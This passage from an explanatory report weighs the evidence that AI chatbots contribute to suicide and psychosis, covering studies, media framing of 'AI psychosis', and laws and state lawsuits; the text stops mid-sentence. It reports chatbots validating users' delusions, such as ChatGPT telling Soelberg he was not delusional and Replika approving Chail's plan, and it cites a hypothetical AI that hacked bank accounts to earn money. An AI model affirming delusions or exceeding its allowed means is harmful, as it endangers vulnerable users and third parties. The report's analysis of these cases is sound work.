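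### What a chat log can prove

Some chat logs give better evidence than others of what a person would have done without the chatbot. If a boy writes that he will confide in his mother that evening, the chatbot argues against it and he then says nothing to her, the log records a change of plan and a likely reason for it. A log in which he is miserable for weeks and the chatbot is kind but doesn't help gives little evidence of what he would have done without it.

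A therapist's notes or messages to friends from the same period may show that someone was getting worse before he ever used the chatbot, or that he changed abruptly after particular conversations with it. But even the complete chat log that Sophie Rottenberg's mother gave to NPR cannot show whom Sophie might have told instead of the chatbot.

Doctors can judge a chatbot's role more easily when the patient is alive. In the 2026 case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians could watch how the patient's condition and willingness to accept treatment changed, which nobody can do after a suicide. They concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

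*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, also from 2026, suggests questions for clinicians to ask, such as whether a patient has turned to AI in a crisis and what happened. If many clinicians asked them, their notes would provide records made before a death and not for a lawsuit. The framework treats AI as something that may ease or worsen an existing vulnerability, so its questions allow for either effect.

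### What OpenAI's estimates count

The best-known figures on how often ChatGPT users discuss suicide come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

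If the share is still 0.15%, then 1.8 million of the 1.2 billion weekly users would write something alarming each week. That count doesn't show why they felt that way, and many of them were probably suicidal before they opened the app. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* (Campbell, Babb and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 national survey in which 20% of American high school students said they had seriously considered attempting suicide in the past year.

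OpenAI warns that the behaviour is so rare that small differences in measurement could change the figures a lot. It compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its system wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, those errors would account for two-thirds of the 0.15% estimate. OpenAI does not say how far it corrected for such errors. The system could also miss people who hint at suicide without mentioning it, which would make the estimate too low.

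Even if the figure is right, very few of these people die soon afterwards. About 2,050 of 1.2 billion people would die by suicide in an average week. If OpenAI's system had flagged all of them, they would still be only about one in 900 of the people flagged. A log full of alarming messages is therefore a poor predictor of suicide, although it can look like an obvious warning afterwards.

### Tests of chatbots' replies

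Researchers can test a chatbot without waiting for anyone to come to harm. In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama 30 questions about suicide (*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, 2026). Thirteen clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. The researchers asked each question 100 times through each company's consumer app and 100 times through its application programming interface (API), which other companies use to build products on the model. An AI classifier then judged whether each of the 30,000 replies directly answered the question.

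The apps answered very-high-risk questions directly 4.6% of the time, and the APIs 24.8%. For high-risk questions, the figures were 48.4% and 80.1%. This suggests that much of the protection comes from safeguards companies add to their own apps, so a small company that builds a companion on somebody else's model, as Chai did, may have to add its own safeguards. The researchers gave the models no instructions through the API, so a finished product would probably fall between the two results.

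Direct answers are not always bad. For a question about coping with suicidal thoughts, the researchers counted advice to contact a helpline as direct and a flat refusal as indirect. They also counted one reply to a riskier question as direct, although it only told the user to see a doctor. The percentages therefore don't measure how often replies were dangerous, but the gap between apps and APIs is too large to dismiss.

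*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on other research, in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review of such tests, found that chatbots do best when the risk is obviously low or high and worse when it is moderate or ambiguous. In one study, chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time when a user only implied that they were suicidal. In another, unsafe content increased over the course of longer conversations. Companion chatbots generally did worse than general-purpose ones with simulated teenagers.

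The standard for a good reply varies too. In *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise*, a 2025 article in the medical journal BMJ, Stokel-Walker reported a Polish study in which none of 29 chatbots responded adequately to a simulated crisis. Zuromski and colleagues write that most of the chatbots in the same study offered emergency resources, but often with inaccurate details. Many studies give chatbots credit for providing a helpline number, yet in interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, none said they had called the suggested line, and some found the suggestion distressing.

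Chatbots' replies about suicide have improved. Campbell and colleagues found more thorough replies in summer 2024 than in spring 2023, when only one of three chatbots mentioned 988. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians judged that it gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. But OpenAI wrote the standards and chose the conversations, and the clinicians who rated replies on mental health agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

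Most tests send a chatbot a single message that a researcher wrote. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article by researchers who want tests of whole conversations, argues that users get into trouble gradually, over days or weeks. If so, a chatbot could pass nearly every single-message test and still be dangerous to someone who talks to it every night. Tests can show that a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous replies, which makes it more plausible that the product raises the risk of suicide for some users, but they cannot measure any increase because no one in the test is suicidal.

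### Surveys and patient records

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These figures are probably too high, since teenagers may differ over what counts as encouragement and some give joke answers to surveys. But even a small fraction of 14.7% would be a serious problem.

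A survey taken at one time also can't show whether the distress or the heavy chatbot use came first. The same review cites a large study that followed young people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. Troubled teenagers would then be heavy users even if chatbots did them no harm. The finding doesn't rule out harm, since a depressed teenager may turn to a chatbot and get worse because of it.

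Patient records have the advantage that a clinician has seen the person. Researchers at Aarhus University searched Danish psychiatric records for mentions of chatbots. According to PsyPost, they found 181 notes about 126 patients and judged that 38 of those patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences. The most common was worsening delusions, in 11 patients. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who worked on the study, concluded that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness.

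His advice is a sensible precaution, but the study had no comparison group. The notes also existed only because a patient or clinician had brought up the subject, so the 38 patients are probably an undercount. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that such entries clearly increased over time, but they would have increased anyway as more patients used chatbots and more clinicians heard about the danger.

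A much smaller study suggests that chatbots can also do harm by seeming to reject users, whereas the lawsuits mostly complain that a chatbot was too agreeable. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* covers 28 Nigerian patients seen between April and August 2025, 12 of whom reported stress related to AI. Three said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after a chatbot seemed to reject or dismiss them. Three people are too few to establish a rate, but their accounts are a reason to be careful about making chatbots refuse whenever a user mentions suicide.

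Better evidence would come from recording people's mental health before they start using a chatbot and then following them over time. Zuromski and colleagues know of no study that has done this for young people and suicide risk. A study that counted deaths would need to be very large. Among 100,000 people with average risk, about nine would die by suicide in a year. If chatbots raised the risk by 50%, about 14 would die, but even if chatbots had no effect, there would be about a 7% chance of at least 14 deaths. Detecting a 10% rise would take ten million people or more.

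Researchers could follow fewer people if they counted suicide attempts or measured suicidal thoughts instead of counting deaths. Companies could randomly assign users to different safe replies and measure which ones lead people to contact a friend or helpline. This experiment would be ethical as long as nobody knew beforehand which reply was better. It would show how to make a chatbot safer, but not whether the chatbot had contributed to any past death.

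### Users who say a chatbot helped

Maples and colleagues surveyed users of Replika, a companion app, and reported in 2024 that 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The app ran on a much older model than today's chatbots do. People who dislike a companion app also tend to stop using it, so they were less likely to be in the survey.

These reports have the same weakness as the lawsuits, because neither a woman who says a chatbot saved her nor a widow who blames one for her husband's death knows what would have happened without it. It would be inconsistent to accept one kind of story and dismiss the other. However, people whom a chatbot helped can describe it themselves, while those who died cannot say whether it helped or hurt.

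Zuromski and colleagues, who work for the crisis service Crisis Text Line, report that text conversations with trained people reduce distress in the short term, but that there is too little evidence to say whether they reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour. A chatbot may well provide short-term comfort too. Laura Vowels, a psychologist who studies chatbots, told Stokel-Walker that banning them from this role could backfire, partly because mental health services are stretched. For someone facing a two-year wait for treatment, a mediocre chatbot may be better than nothing, though a dangerous one would not be.

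### Looking for an effect in national statistics

If chatbots were causing a large rise in suicide, the rise should have begun to appear in the United States, where many people use them. Instead, suicides there fell slightly from a peak of 49,476 in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Trust for America's Health's *Combined Deaths from Alcohol, Drugs and Suicide Declined by 16% in 2024* (2026) reports that the suicide rate fell in 2024 and that provisional data suggest another fall in 2025.

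Young people's suicide rates have fallen as well. The Jed Foundation's *New CDC Data Show Youth Suicide Rates Are Declining* found significant declines between 2021 and 2024 at ages 10 to 14, 15 to 19 and 20 to 24. Newsday reported that in 2024 the rate fell significantly only among people in their late twenties and early thirties. The findings probably differ because the foundation started from 2021, when youth rates peaked.

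These figures are good evidence against a large effect, at least up to 2024, but they can't rule out a smaller one. KFF suggests that the 988 helpline, wider benefits and distance from the pandemic may have contributed to the fall. If those changes prevented 2,000 deaths in a year and chatbots added 500, the total would still go down. For the same reason, the fall isn't good evidence that chatbots prevented suicides.

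Most countries could not run even this check. WHO estimated suicide rates for 183 member states in 2021, and only 86 of them had death records good enough to use directly.

### How incident databases collect cases

AI incident databases accept cases on much weaker evidence than any of this. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, takes submissions from anyone who can point to a published report, and its editors accept events where an AI system is only alleged to have caused harm. The OECD's monitor gathers news articles automatically and uses AI to classify them. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, write that both databases document harms as the news media describe them.

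Including allegations is reasonable, because a database that waited for verdicts would contain almost no chatbot deaths, but leaving out the word "alleged" is a problem. The monitor's entry on the Danish records, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), says that use of chatbots has "directly led to" worse mental health "and even suicides". The researchers had looked for potentially harmful consequences, which is much weaker than showing that chatbots caused harm. The entry also mentions a study of 54,000 patients, which sounds like far more evidence than 38 cases.

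That entry is also about a study, not a new event. If one of the 38 patients had already appeared in the news, the monitor could contain the same harm twice.

Because the databases depend on news, a rise in entries may only reflect a rise in reporting. Suppose 4,500 people who had discussed suicide with a chatbot died every year. If reporters heard about five of them one year and 50 the next, entries would rise tenfold while the number of deaths stayed the same. Reporting is likely to increase like this after a famous lawsuit, when more families think to search the person's phone and more editors want the story. Sorting cases by date of death would help a little, but only a count of all such deaths could show a trend.

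The news also supplies researchers with examples. Campbell and colleagues state as fact that conversations with AI have "induced" adolescents to die by suicide. They date Sewell Setzer's first use of Character.AI to October 2024, eight months after his death and the same month his mother filed her lawsuit. They also attribute the Belgian man's chatbot to Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote a different program called ELIZA in the 1960s. Zuromski and colleagues refer to "documented cases of serious harms resulting from chatbot interactions" and say in the same sentence that no research has followed users over time. A journalist who cites either article may seem to have scientific support for a claim that came from a newspaper.

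### How drug regulators handle unproven reports

Drug regulators have long experience with this kind of evidence. Doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect without proving that the drug caused it. Regulators treat a cluster of similar reports as a signal to investigate, then look for better evidence in trials or in the records of people who did and did not take the drug. They don't use the number of reports to measure how often the harm occurs, because publicity alone can lead to more reports.

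Early reports could not show which of two drug scares about suicide was justified. After reports of suicidal behaviour among people taking varenicline, a drug that helps smokers quit, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required its most prominent warning in 2009. A trial of about 8,000 smokers later found no significant increase in serious psychiatric problems, and the agency removed the warning in 2016. Doctors had also reported suicidal thoughts in some patients on antidepressants. In 2004 the FDA combined 24 trials in children and adolescents and found suicidal thinking or behaviour in about 4% of those on the drugs and 2% of those on a placebo. None of the participants died by suicide. The FDA's warning on antidepressants is still in force.

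Reports of chatbot-linked deaths so far amount to a signal, meaning evidence of a possible causal link that has yet to be confirmed. According to a survey of reported harms in Psychiatric Times (October 2025), there was no known systematic monitoring. A monitoring system would need to record which model a person used, for how long and what the model wrote, along with comparable information about users who came to no harm. Chatbot companies hold most of this information, and newspapers can supply very little of it.

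Chatbots are harder to study than drugs in that they change quickly. Varenicline was the same chemical in 2016 as in 2009, so the trial's result applied to the drug doctors were still prescribing. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model within six months of Adam Raine's death. A seven-year study would describe a product that no longer existed, so researchers would have to keep measuring as the models changed.

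## How labels and framing affect public fear of AI

Public fear of AI depends partly on things that have little to do with the size of the danger, such as how easily people can recall an example and what journalists call the problem.

### How fear can outgrow the evidence

The availability heuristic is the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It often works because common events tend to be easy to remember, but it fails when an event is memorable for some other reason. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) cites research in which people's estimates of the main causes of death were related to how much media coverage each cause received. This is only a correlation, but most people probably had few other sources for their estimates. Many people can now name a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot, but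 few could name one who used a chatbot for homework and came to no harm, because news outlets don't report such cases.

Kasperson and colleagues used the term "social amplification of risk" for the way scientists, journalists, campaigners, government agencies and people's friends make a danger seem larger or smaller as they pass on information about it. One of their examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They wrote that nobody was likely to die from the radiation it released, yet it led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and more opposition to nuclear power. Meanwhile the public took relatively little interest in smoking, radon gas in homes or driving without a seat belt.

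The alarm an accident causes seems to depend partly on what people think it reveals. A train crash can kill many people without much wider effect, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause great alarm if it suggests that nobody understands or controls the system. Deaths linked to chatbots seem to fit this description, since even the companies that make chatbots cannot fully predict what the chatbots will write.

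Kasperson and colleagues rejected the idea of a "true" risk that the public distorts. They argued that public reaction can correct experts who count only deaths, injuries and damage, so on their account a strong reaction may be reasonable. This view is hard to reconcile with the test of disproportionality, which requires measuring the harm separately from the reaction to it.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how alarm can reinforce itself through an availability cascade, in which people who know little about a danger believe in it because others seem to, and what they say then persuades more people. People with doubts keep quiet to avoid looking callous. As people mention the danger more often, it becomes easier to recall and therefore more believable.

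One of their examples is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, estimated from early animal-test results that Alar would give cancer to about one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to it. The television programme *60 Minutes*, which had covered Dungeons & Dragons four years earlier, presented the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. Other media repeated it, celebrities joined the protests, and many schools stopped serving apples. The US Environmental Protection Agency put the risk at one in 111,000, but by then demand for apples had collapsed. The manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States that year. The agency later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000.

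Politics helped drive the cascade, because no official wanted to tell worried parents to wait for more research. Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs", and Becker would have called many of them moral entrepreneurs. But Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem, so showing that a belief spread through a cascade doesn't show that it is false. In footnotes, they mention that others thought the warning about Alar rested on solid science, and they "plead guilty" to choosing vivid examples that exploit their readers' reliance on the availability heuristic.

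A cascade also differs from many people reacting separately to the same danger. When ten newspapers repeat one family's story, they add no new evidence.

### Where the term "AI psychosis" came from

A name can make a danger easier to recall by grouping scattered events together. This seems to have happened with "AI psychosis", although the concern is older than the term. In 2023, Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in a psychiatric journal whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. The subject reached a much wider public in 2025. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites a Rolling Stone article from that May about people losing relatives to AI-fuelled spiritual fantasies, and New York Times articles from June and August about users whose conversations had spiralled into delusion.

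By September the phenomenon had several names but no agreed definition. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), also with Au Yeung as first author, noted that researchers and journalists were using "chatbot psychosis", "ChatGPT psychosis" and "AI psychosis" interchangeably. The paper used "AI psychosis" for any onset or worsening of "adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged use of AI. That definition would include someone with an anxiety disorder who worried more and slept badly after long evenings with a chatbot, even though psychiatrists would not consider those symptoms psychosis.

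*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) lists four of the best-known cases that people have called "AI psychosis". Jaswant Singh Chail tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 after a chatbot on the companion app Replika approved of his plan. The other three cases involve Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine and Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025.

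Two of these four are doubtful examples of psychosis, since neither Sewell's diagnoses nor the account from the law firm representing Adam's family included delusions.

The Adams case fits the word much better. Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology marketing executive, believed that his 83-year-old mother, Adams, was spying on him and trying to poison him. When he told ChatGPT about his fears, it agreed with them and assured him that he was not delusional. That was a serious failure, because anyone who asks whether he is losing touch with reality may act on the answer. But police had recorded his heavy drinking and threats of suicide since 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. The conversations show that ChatGPT supported his delusions, but not that it created them or that Adams would have lived without it. At least one newspaper nevertheless reported that a chatbot had convinced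 him to kill her.

### Objections to the name

Nielsen and Osler argue that the term groups people by the subject of their delusions, which is a poor guide to what is wrong with them. People with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease may all believe that their neighbours are spying on them, but they may need different treatment. Delusions about machines also predate AI. An 1810 account describes James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him.

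The term also implies a cause, especially in the form "AI-induced psychosis". Nielsen and Osler compare this to speaking of "job loss psychosis". Losing a job may well contribute to a breakdown, but psychiatrists would look for other factors too. Journalists who use the term risk giving a single-cause explanation.

Nielsen and Osler also suggest that, given how many people use chatbots, doctors would be seeing far more cases of psychosis if chatbots could cause it in healthy people. This argument is weaker because nobody is counting cases systematically, and a small increase could go unnoticed.

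An imprecise label can also make ordinary beliefs look like symptoms. Au Yeung and colleagues describe three main themes in the reported cases: spiritual or messianic delusions, belief in a conscious or godlike AI, and the conviction that a chatbot returns the user's love. But they also cite a July 2026 YouGov poll of 1,110 American adults that found roughly 10% to 20% believed AI systems were already conscious. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases does not count beliefs that are normal in a person's culture as delusions, and a belief held by at least one adult in ten is hard to treat as a symptom on its own.

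People who fear being called psychotic may hide their chatbot conversations from the relatives and doctors best placed to notice a problem. The label could even change the condition it describes. Au Yeung and colleagues warn that people may interpret their own experiences through a label they first met online or in conversation with a chatbot. The young curators of Blue Whale are a comparable case.

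### Why a rough name may still help

The best argument for the name is that clinicians may be more likely to spot a pattern if they have a word for it, as Au Yeung and colleagues suggest. They want doctors who see a patient with new psychosis or mania to ask about chatbots as routinely as they ask about drugs. A doctor would ask which chatbot the patient uses, for how long, whether they use it at night, whether it has influenced important decisions, and how they react to going without it. The name may also help relatives. A woman whose husband talks to a chatbot until dawn might think it is a new hobby, unless she has heard that such conversations sometimes accompany a serious illness.

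The products also have a real fault. Au Yeung and colleagues report that every language model they tested in 2025 reinforced delusions to some degree in simulated conversations modelled on press accounts. On average, the models offered safety advice in only about 40% of the turns where it was appropriate.

Despite their objections, Nielsen and Osler accept that a striking name can put pressure on companies. They think public criticism probably led OpenAI to make GPT-5 less agreeable, although the company made it friendlier again within weeks because users complained. The timing is consistent with their view, but it doesn't show how much the name contributed, since critics were also describing particular deaths.

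Most of these benefits don't require a claim about cause. Au Yeung and colleagues now call the clinical problem "AI-associated psychosis" to describe a link without asserting that AI caused the illness. Others have proposed "AI-associated delusions", which is more exact because hallucinations and disordered speech are uncommon in the reported cases. A doctor would ask the same questions under either name. Journalists will probably keep using "AI psychosis" because it fits more easily into a headline.

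### The tone of AI news

The tone of AI coverage was already becoming more worried before the term spread. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Attention to AI rose tenfold after the release, and articles associated AI more closely with danger. The researchers don't claim that the release caused the change in tone, though it is the obvious explanation for the extra attention.

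In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied the lessons that news stories seemed to teach. They collected 12,924 English-language articles from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Roughly 8,900 were mainly about AI, and the rest were for comparison. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote a one-sentence moral for each article and chose keywords for it. Human readers checked a sample and rated 96% of GPT-4o's keyword choices and 82% of Gemini's as at least moderately relevant.

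North American articles about AI were more likely to teach caution. Their typical keywords included "risk", "exploitation" and "greed", while articles from elsewhere put more stress on progress and cooperation. But North American news was also gloomier about other subjects:

| Estimated share of articles with a negative tone | North America | The other three regions |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI | 33.1% | 12.8% to 14.7% |
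| Comparison articles | 40.8% | 14.9% to 24.5% |

North American journalists were, if anything, less negative about AI than about other topics. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to contain a cautionary moral before Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, and 5.0 points more likely afterwards.

Adjusting for tone may remove too much. An article about a chatbot harming a child is negative because of the harm, so adjusting for its tone also removes some of the concern about AI that the researchers wanted to measure. The comparison articles are better evidence of a general habit, although they came from the same searches for "AI" and are not a random sample of all news.

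Chung and colleagues coded articles published up to 9 September 2024, the month before Megan Garcia sued, so their results cannot show how journalists wrote about most of the chatbot deaths. Most of the articles also came from North American outlets, so some of the alarmist headlines may reflect the ordinary style of news there.

People in different countries may also remember different dangers. Sunstein (2005) argued in *Precautions against What?* that the availability heuristic helps explain why nations fear different risks. Allaham and colleagues measured which AI harms the news emphasised in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could report more than one kind of harm.

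| Harm | Share of articles | Some differences |
|---|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% | 55.6% in Africa, 43.0% in the Middle East |
| Legal and rights-related, such as loss of privacy and discrimination | 32.9% | 29.5% in Asia, 34.3% in Europe |
| Cognitive, such as effects on mental health and over-reliance | 14.2% | 16.0% in Europe, 11.6% in the Middle East |
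| Content safety, such as sexual or violent material | 8.3% | 15.6% in the Middle East, 6.2% in Asia |
| Existential, such as human extinction | 7.2% | 9.1% in right-leaning outlets, 6.8% in left-leaning ones |
| Environmental | 1.9% | 0.7% in right-leaning outlets, 2.4% in left-leaning ones |

Mental health is only part of the cognitive category, so in this period it was a minor theme compared with jobs and elections. All the articles in the table reported some harm, so the figures don't measure how alarming AI news was overall. GPT-4o assigned the categories, and when the researchers compared its choices with their own, about 15% were plainly wrong.

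The categories are labels too. Allaham and colleagues used the chatbot that encouraged Chail as an example of a content safety risk, while other writers have called the same case AI psychosis. The first label will probably make readers think about what the company allowed the chatbot to write, but the second may make them think about what was wrong with Chail.

### Whether frightening stories change opinions

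Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested how the wording of articles affects readers' beliefs, which counting articles cannot show. In the study, 815 American adults answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read a version that described AI in human terms, for example by referring to how language models "think", and others read the same material without such language.

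Human-like wording in the articles made little or no difference to readers' opinions. On 12 of 13 measures, the evidence favoured no difference between the two versions, and on the other it was inconclusive. The articles' subject seemed to matter more. After reading warnings about catastrophic risks from AI, a separate group of 97 people had a more negative view of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.

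Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the results fit two possibilities. The results fitted a change of opinion about AI's effect on society about 147,000 times better than no change, and a change of opinion about safety testing about 37 times better. The second result is less secure because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the questions could have caused some of the shift. Even the first result shows only what people said minutes after reading pages of warnings, when they could easily guess what the researchers expected. It was unclear whether the warnings made people more afraid of losing control of AI, though that might seem the most likely effect.

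If wording matters so little, renaming "AI psychosis" might do little to calm people who still read the same stories. But Hou and colleagues did not test the word "psychosis", which makes a claim about illness and is not just a stylistic choice.

Other experiments also do not closely resemble reading a news report about a death. In the first study in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. When asked how much each had caused the harm, they gave the AI an average rating of 80 and the user 42. Everyone read the same story, so the difference does not show how framing affects these ratings. The story also included only the AI and the user, and people might have blamed the company that built the system if asked about it.

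*Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) varied the framing of newspaper articles about robots that work alongside people in factories. Readers judged the positive articles more favourably than the negative ones, especially in their emotional response. This shows that they noticed the tone, which is easier to achieve than changing what they think about robots. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2021 experiment with a clearer effect on opinion. People who read about AI as technological progress were more supportive of AI-related policies, while those who read about its risks were less supportive.

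Evidence from surveys is mostly correlational. The same review reports that differences in media framing across Europe correlate with differences in public opinion. News coverage may have produced those opinions, or editors may have printed what their readers already thought. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analysed which survey answers occurred together. Whether people saw AI as a risk or an opportunity was closely related to how useful they found it, and support for legal rules was related to whether they thought the European Union's existing regulation was adequate. The article describes people's views as "strongly shaped by" usefulness, but someone who already fears AI may avoid it and never find it useful.

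Hou and colleagues asked about jobs, safety testing and loss of control, but not about parents' narrower fear that chatbots could harm their children. A parent could be unworried about all three and still be frightened by one report of a teenager's death.

A more direct experiment would randomly assign adults to read either an alarming or a careful report of the same invented case, such as the two versions of the Larkmere story. Researchers could then ask both groups how dangerous they think chatbots are and how many users they think have died, and ask again a month later. The study would need to exclude people at risk of suicide.

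## Laws, lawsuits by states and company changes after the coverage

Lawmakers, regulators and companies acted before there was better evidence about whether chatbots contribute to suicide. Two US federal bodies took up the issue within three weeks of the Raines' lawsuit. On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Five days later Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia told a Senate subcommittee about their sons.

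The deaths were one reason for this interest. Another was the press's revelation in August that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, which had already angered senators from both parties.

### The first chatbot laws

California's SB 243 became law on 13 October 2025. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The companies that run them have five main duties:

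- Tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise.
- Publish and follow a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
- Remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human, and suggest a break.
- Take steps to keep sexually explicit material away from those minors.
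- Report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027.

California's *SB243* also lets people sue a company that injures them by breaking this law. The law's duties apply whether or not chatbots cause suicides, but anyone seeking compensation for a death would face much the same argument about cause as the Raines.

The reports will be less useful than the bill's supporters first intended. An earlier version would have required regular independent audits and two counts, according to a California Legislature analysis: how often a company detected suicidal thoughts in users, and how often its chatbot brought up suicide. A later version only required companies to count their referrals to crisis services and describe their protocols, and the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims lists the same contents for the reports now required. A company that reports 50,000 referrals may have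 a careful chatbot, many distressed users or both. The count of how often a chatbot brings up suicide is much closer to what bereaved families allege, and nobody outside the company can make it. An industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed the bill, according to another analysis, while Californian paediatricians and the campaign group Common Sense Media supported it.

It is also unclear how far the law applies to ChatGPT. The analysis of the later version contrasts general-use models such as ChatGPT with products marketed as companions, such as Replika and Character.AI. But Sophie Rottenberg used ChatGPT as a therapist with a name, so it seems to have met a social need.

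New York had passed a similar law in May 2025 as part of its budget. It requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help, and it requires reminding adults as well as children that the chatbot is not human.

Congress has moved more slowly than the states. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots for minors, require companies to check users' ages, and punish companies whose chatbots encourage suicide. The following June, PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) still described a "policy vacuum left by Congress" that states were filling with their own rules.

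| Measure | Main provisions on chatbots | Latest stage reported |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Suicide protocol, regular reminders | In force since November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Suicide protocol, reminders for minors, annual reports, right to sue | In force since January 2026; first reports due from July 2027 |
| GUARD Act | Ban on companions for minors, age checks | Introduced October 2025; not law by June 2026 |
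| SAFE KIDS Act | Federal framework for children's safety and privacy and for parents' control | Introduced in the Senate, June 2026 |
| Kim and Husted's bill | Parental safeguards; no encouragement of self-harm or romance with children | Introduced in the Senate, July 2026 |

These bills compete with broader proposals on children's safety online. The House of Representatives passed a package on 29 June 2026 by a large majority. On 5 August a Senate committee approved four separate proposals on addictive design and AI chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators called the House package "toothless". Both parties want a law, and the dispute is mostly about how strict it should be.

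### Why the states are suing over deception

State attorneys general can sue companies on behalf of the public. In December 2025 a group of them wrote to AI companies, asking them to commit by 16 January to more safety testing, procedures for recalling faulty products and keeping decisions about safety separate from decisions about revenue. Kentucky then sued the maker of Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls this the first state action against an AI chatbot.

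On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, said the company had suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived users about the dangers, according to AP's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. Within two weeks, a coalition led by New York and California was investigating OpenAI.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in their own courts. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints, so the suits are closer to a single shared argument than to separate investigations that reached the same result.

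These suits mainly allege that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe without good grounds. Under a typical consumer protection law, a state has to show that a company made misleading claims about its product, but not that the product caused a particular suicide.

The states can avoid most of the difficulties in the private suits by comparing what OpenAI told parents with what ChatGPT does. PPC Land reported that Florida's complaint, for example, quotes LinkedIn advertisements that promised parents "always-on teen safety protections". Oregon's lawyers say that the version of ChatGPT for teenagers did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide. Testing that claim is far easier than finding out why a boy died, because anyone with a parent's account and a child's account could do it.

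A state still needs evidence of harm to show that ChatGPT is dangerous enough to make the word "safe" misleading. OpenAI can reply that nobody expects a product never to fail, and it said in its statement on the October suits that "no system can be perfect". A more specific promise, such as that parents will receive an alert, is harder to defend if it turns out to be false. The size of any payment may also depend on how much harm a court finds.

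Three more states sued in the following weeks:

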